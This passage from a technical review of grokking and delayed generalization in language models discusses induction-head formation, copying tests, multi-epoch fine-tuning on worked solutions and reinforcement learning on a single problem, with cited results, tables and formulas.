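They also measured how much a model benefits from context, by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period.

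For small models, there is strong evidence that the heads cause most of this improvement. Removing them greatly reduced the benefit from context. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, showed hardly any improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that one layer was enough to form the heads, the improvement appeared there too. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, sometimes from only 15 checkpoints. Some broader change, such as learning to combine layers, might produce both the heads and the improvement.

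The change is large enough to cause a visible bump in the average training loss. Because the text is mostly new, held-out loss improves at the same time, so this is a phase change without grokking, like those Nanda and colleagues found on unlimited data.

A cleaner single-pass experiment comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small models for exactly one epoch on a billion tokens and varied the number of sequences per batch, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, C. The heads emerged after roughly

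574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. Larger batches need fewer updates but more text, about 400 million tokens instead of 46 million. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted published models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Checkpoint studies can miss a change this early and brief. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first published OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch it. The ten OLMoE checkpoints are much too far apart to show it.

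Induction heads depend on repetition within one text, which doesn't require a model to train on the same text again. In the simplified theory of Zucchet and colleagues, a relevant token that occurs several times in the context receives more attention from the start, and the initial plateau shortens in proportion. Aoyama and colleagues found that text with more repeated word pairs produced stronger heads, although the heads didn't emerge significantly earlier.

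### Copying long after the loss levels off

Lv and colleagues used a harder copying test and found a much later change. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 random strings followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to produce that string's remaining 6 tokens. Training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion. With dropout, the surge came earlier, at about 10 billion, and weight decay improved final accuracy. The researchers see this sensitivity to regularization as another similarity to grokking.

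They also found that models trained with different batch sizes began to copy after about the same number of updates, 38,000. This doesn't match the formula for induction heads, which predicts 40 percent fewer updates when the batch is four times as large. The formula also predicts that the first heads form in under 1,000 updates in this setting, so the copying test probably measures a later stage.

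Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if all six tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it gets all six right only 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶). At 0.9 per token, it succeeds 53 percent of the time. Steady progress on single tokens would therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

The comparison also lacks a training set that the model has already fitted. In reply to reviewers, Lv and colleagues agree that average training loss doesn't show when copying on the training text has stopped improving. They suggest a better indicator from Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. This benefit from context leveled off after about 4,000 updates. But Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanisms behind a constant benefit may still change, since the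 same advantage becomes harder to achieve as the model gets better at predicting the 50th token. Copying on the training text may therefore have kept improving too. The random strings are also unlike anything in that text, so the delay could be the time needed to extend an existing skill to a harder case.

### Progress before correct answers

Yang, Guo and colleagues reported an even longer delay in *From Copying to Composition* (October 2026). Their prompts define endings for invented words and show examples of three of the four possible combinations, and the model has to produce the fourth. If "big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak, then "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", outputs "wug-or-um".

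The researchers blocked the model's access to single words in the prompt to see which ones determined its choice. In OLMo-2-7B, the closest example had more influence at first, but the word in the question became more influential between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the answer unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. Only four of 16 published series of checkpoints ended clearly above chance. In all four, the influence of the question had exceeded that of the example at least once by the time accuracy passed chance.

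This resembles the hidden progress in modular addition before test accuracy rose, but there are no memorized examples here and no gap between training and held-out performance. Each prompt uses new endings, and the study measures two aspects of the same answers. The task also doesn't determine the order of the two changes. When Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on such prompts, the change in influence and the rise in accuracy happened at the same time, or accuracy rose first.

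### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use an invented rule that occurs nowhere else in the corpus. The researchers would choose at random which examples of the rule to insert into the pretraining text and which to withhold, as Wei and colleagues did with passages in their memorization study, so that the two sets would not differ systematically in word frequency or difficulty.

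The runs should use the same model, background text, number of updates and number of inserted examples, counting repeats. With 25,600 insertions, one run could use 100 distinct examples 256 times each, another 1,600 examples 16 times each, and a third 25,600 examples once each. A run without insertions would show what the model can do by guessing or by using related patterns in ordinary text. Fewer distinct examples also carry less information about the rule, so some runs should keep the number of distinct examples fixed and vary only the number of repeats.

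The researchers would score inserted and withheld examples in the same format at closely spaced checkpoints, without fine-tuning, and record probabilities as well as accuracy. They would have to set the groups and thresholds before looking at the curves.

Grokking would mean that the model first gets nearly all the inserted examples right while doing no better on the withheld ones than the model without insertions, then learns the withheld ones much later. If scores on both rise together, however late or suddenly, the result is a phase change. If the gap between inserted and withheld examples appears only with 256 exposures, the effect depends on heavy repetition even when nearly all the other text is new.

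## Many epochs on small sets after pretraining

Pretraining uses most text no more than a few times. Developers then train the same models on much smaller datasets, sometimes for many epochs.

Training after pretraining mainly uses two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining but counts only the response tokens. For reasoning models, the responses are long worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no written solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

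Epoch counts in fine-tuning vary widely. According to Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Olmo 3 trained for two epochs on over two million examples, while the recipes s1 and LIMO went over small sets of worked solutions 5 and 15 times. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning before an answer.)

### Fewer solutions, more epochs

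Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether such repetition helps. They fine-tuned three models that had only been pretrained, using 200 to 51,200 worked solutions for 1 to 256 epochs. Each update used one solution, so the number of updates is the number of solutions times the number of epochs. Every run started from the pretrained model.

The tests were two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives average accuracy in percent for runs of 51,200 updates. The last column is the share of training tokens that were Olmo 3's top prediction given the preceding text.

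| Epochs | Distinct solutions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens correct (Olmo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo 3 scored more than twice as high after 128 epochs on 400 solutions as after one epoch on 51,200. Both runs used the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run, which should have given that run an advantage.

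The gains stopped at about the point where the models had memorized their training solutions. Token accuracy is the share of training tokens that a model ranks first, so a model at 100 percent can recite the solutions word for word. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest adding epochs until token accuracy stops rising. That would be too late for the smallest model, which scored best after 8 epochs, at 96 percent token accuracy, and then lost more than half of its score.

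Loss on held-out worked solutions rose during this improvement, a pattern researchers would call overfitting in pretraining. Loss can rise while test scores improve because it measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution, while the tests check only the final answer.

### Answers that the model finishes

Much of the improvement came from finishing. After one epoch, Olmo 3 finished 31 percent of its GPQA answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, and 43 percent of those were correct. After 16 epochs it finished 99 percent, and 41 percent of those were correct. The overall scores are then

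0.31 × 0.43 ≈ 0.13 after one epoch

0.99 × 0.41 ≈ 0.40 after 16 epochs

The score tripled although finished answers were no more likely to be right. (The study's main results give somewhat lower scores for these two runs, 11.5 and 34.0 percent.) Reasoning may still have improved, because the few answers that the single-epoch model finished may have been to easier questions. If so, the other model did equally well on harder ones.

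Training on wrong solutions also worked. After 16 epochs on 400 solutions with incorrect final answers, Olmo 3 scored 29.3 percent on GPQA, compared with 23.4 percent after training on correct ones. AIME scores were similar for both. Wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, which may have helped. Still, the models seem to have learned how to carry a long solution through to an answer more than the mathematics in it.

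### Distinct solutions still help

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, made a similar comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All three of their runs had 640 updates:

| Distinct solutions | Epochs | Solutions per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

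Eight epochs on the small set beat one epoch on the large set, but eight epochs on the large set did best. That last run processed eight times as many examples, so it used far more compute. Repetition is therefore a good use of a limited number of updates, but these results don't justify discarding data.

Ren and colleagues also saw a late rise in scores that could be mistaken for delayed generalization. When they trained on mathematics alone, scores on other tasks, such as coding, first fell below those of the pretrained model and later rose above them. Responses became very long during the dip and shorter during the recovery. At early checkpoints, the models often kept exploring unproductive paths. This differs from the problem in modular arithmetic, where memorized answers outweigh the rule in the model's output.

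### Costs that appear later

Fine-tuning on a narrow set can make a model forget other things. Kopiczko and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores fell both when they trained for more epochs on 200 solutions and when they trained for a single epoch on larger sets, but the drop was smaller with repetition.

Repeating a small dataset can also make a model's skills easier to lose in later training, and a test right after the first training can miss this. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for about eight epochs on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, and another copy for one epoch on 4,480 such solutions. Both then solved about 95 percent of the test problems. After one more epoch on unrelated everyday instructions, the first copy fell to 86.0 percent, while the second stayed at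 94.8 percent. At three times the learning rate, 20 updates on such instructions lowered the first copy's score to 59.3 percent.

A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time. It stayed at about 95 percent, so the damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems. The size of the damage varied widely between runs, all of which trained small add-on weights rather than the full model.

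Five updates on new worked solutions restored almost all of the lost accuracy, so the ability was still there. Mixing a few of the original solutions into the later training prevented the loss in a gentler version of the test.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model could already reliably do every step except the last, which was to take the cube root of 2,048. The answer is about 12.7, although the dataset lists 12.8.

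Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each copy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36 to about 74 percent, roughly the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 1,860, the model trained on the sail problem was responding to that problem with multilingual gibberish that had the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems were still normal.

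By then the model had been given the problem about 238,000 times, more than twice as often as the modular-division network was given each equation. But it wrote new attempts every time, so it was not training on the same text. The run resembles Sheikh's third copy in that respect.

A model that always succeeds should have nothing left to learn. The update weights each attempt by its advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

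where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero. If one fails, its advantage is about −2.6 and each of the others gets about +0.4, so a rare failure has a large effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues also gave the model a bonus for varied output, which kept such failures coming. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150.

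Failures can also become too rare to be useful. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting new attempts from the first part of failed ones.

### Comparison with grokking

| Part of the definition | Modular division | One-problem reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has fitted its training set | Yes, within about 110 epochs | Yes, before step 100 |
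| Held-out performance is still poor at that point | Yes, hardly better than chance | No, MATH500 accuracy is already about 70 percent |
| Held-out examples belong to the same task | Yes, equations from the same table | Only loosely, since they cover many areas of mathematics |
| A large improvement follows much later | Yes, to nearly 100 percent | A small one, to 74 percent on MATH500 |

When the model was trained on the sail problem, its MATH500 accuracy was 69.8 percent at step 60, so about nine tenths of the total gain came before it fully mastered that problem. Accuracy improved further after the model had fit the problem, but there was no long period of failure on new problems like that seen in grokking.

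Wang, Yang and colleagues also distinguish their result from grokking on the grounds that weight decay made no difference. MATH500 accuracy was 71.8 percent without it and 71.4 percent with it. This is weaker evidence, because some networks grok without weight decay. The run may also have been too short for weight decay to have an effect. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate of one millionth for similar runs. At that rate, even a weight decay of 1 would need about a million updates to shrink the weights substantially, and the run on the sail problem had about 15,000.

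### Gains without a correct answer

Several controls show how much the model could improve with little or no information about the right answer:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| The sail problem, solved by the model itself, in the prompt | 59.0 |
| Training only with the bonus for varied output | 63.4 |
| Reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4 |
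| Reward for the correct answer | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from learning to give an answer in the required format. Before training, only 60 percent of the model's responses to MATH500 had an answer in that format, partly because many repeated themselves endlessly. Rewarding correct answers added 7.4 points beyond the gain from formatting. For a 7-billion-parameter model, putting the solved example in the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0 to 75.4 percent without any training, and reinforcement learning reached 79.2 percent.

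The listed answer mattered less than one might expect. Rewarding 12.7 worked about as well as rewarding 12.8. Rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, still produced 57.0 percent.

Wu and colleagues asked whether training on one problem works only when a model already has the ability the task requires, which they measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training on one problem raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8 percent to between 58.7 and 65.2 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the full training set. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, training on one example left accuracy at about 1 percent, while the full set raised it from 1.5 to 42.6 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, gained almost nothing on MATH500 from training on one problem.

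Some of Qwen's prior ability may come from having memorized test questions. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time. But one-problem training also helped on a type of puzzle for which Wu and colleagues found no such memorization, so leaked test questions can't fully explain its effect. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to physics, chemistry and biology, again by training on a single problem.

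### How common late gains are

With slightly more data, the late gains mostly disappear. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on eight problems and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 before its training reward leveled off, and at most 1.5 points afterwards. Llama models mastered their eight problems faster but generalized less to new ones, often reaching correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Further pretraining on mathematics, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, made a Llama model generalize much better.

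On larger sets, test accuracy levels off in the usual way. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a 20-epoch run on a standard mathematics training set. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while test accuracy stayed at around 72 percent.

Reinforcement learning can also improve abruptly for a simpler reason. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability

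1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.8 percent when p is 0.001 and 57 percent when p is 0.1. Early successes are rare, but each one makes the next more likely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that learning a new behavior depends on the expected number of groups that contain such a success, and that near the threshold, whether the model learns the behavior depends on luck. The paper compares the sudden transitions with grokking and the formation of induction heads. Induction heads are the closer match because these transitions, unlike grokking, don't require the model to fit its training set first.

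### Facts and inferences learned from scratch

The clearest example of grokking on knowledge-like data comes from transformers without pretraining. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The network had to combine two facts without writing down the step between them. For example, it should infer when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training set contained all the facts and some of the inferences.

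The network fitted its training set after about 14,000 updates, or roughly 23 epochs. Until then, its accuracy on new inferences had never exceeded 9.2 percent. This accuracy approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many updates, or over 1,100 epochs.

The delay depended on the ratio of inferences to facts in the training set. With 18 inferences per fact, accuracy on new inferences reached 96.7 percent before the network had fitted its training set. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay. These results are consistent with the idea that weight decay favors the more efficient circuit. With 7.2 inferences per fact, memorizing everything means storing 8.2 items per fact, while the general method requires at most two copies of each fact, one for each step.

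The need for a second copy also limits what the network learns, because the network stores a fact in its later layers only if training includes inferences that use the fact as the second step. After two million updates, its accuracy was still zero on inferences from facts it had seen only on their own. A task that compares two facts did not have this limit, because the network looks up both facts in the same layers.

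Natural text rarely contains enough inferences per fact for grokking. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) tries to raise the ratio by adding generated data to real-world questions. Even with a higher ratio, the result may not carry over to large models. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) warns that language models have much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently from the networks in these controlled experiments. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) points out that most grokking experiments keep the facts fixed, although someone who has mastered a rule can apply it to new facts immediately.

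*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is even more skeptical, noting that researchers who produced grokking on other kinds of data did so by making the initial weights much larger. The invented facts are a partial exception, but they are still random symbols in a closed dataset.

### When the solution is already there

A network with random initial weights has to learn the general solution during training. A pretrained model may already have one but use it unreliably. In that case, a gain late in training can come from using it more often. The model may finish more answers, follow the format or choose a better approach, without forming a new circuit to replace memorized answers. That would explain why training on one problem is enough for some models, and why training on wrong solutions can work as well as training on correct ones.

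However, an ability can be "already there" to different degrees. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts has the ability in some sense, but a user would never notice. Full-scale reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by 41 points, and it would be a stretch to call all of that gain elicitation.

Sheikh tested the multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The pretrained model succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases, although it could solve most of a small sample when given four times as many tokens. After the same number of fine-tuning updates, the copy trained repeatedly on a few solutions reached 37.9 percent, while the copy that saw many solutions once each reached 66.3 percent. A third copy, trained on new solutions to the same few problems, scored in between, so the shortage of problems and the repeated texts both seem to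 have limited learning.
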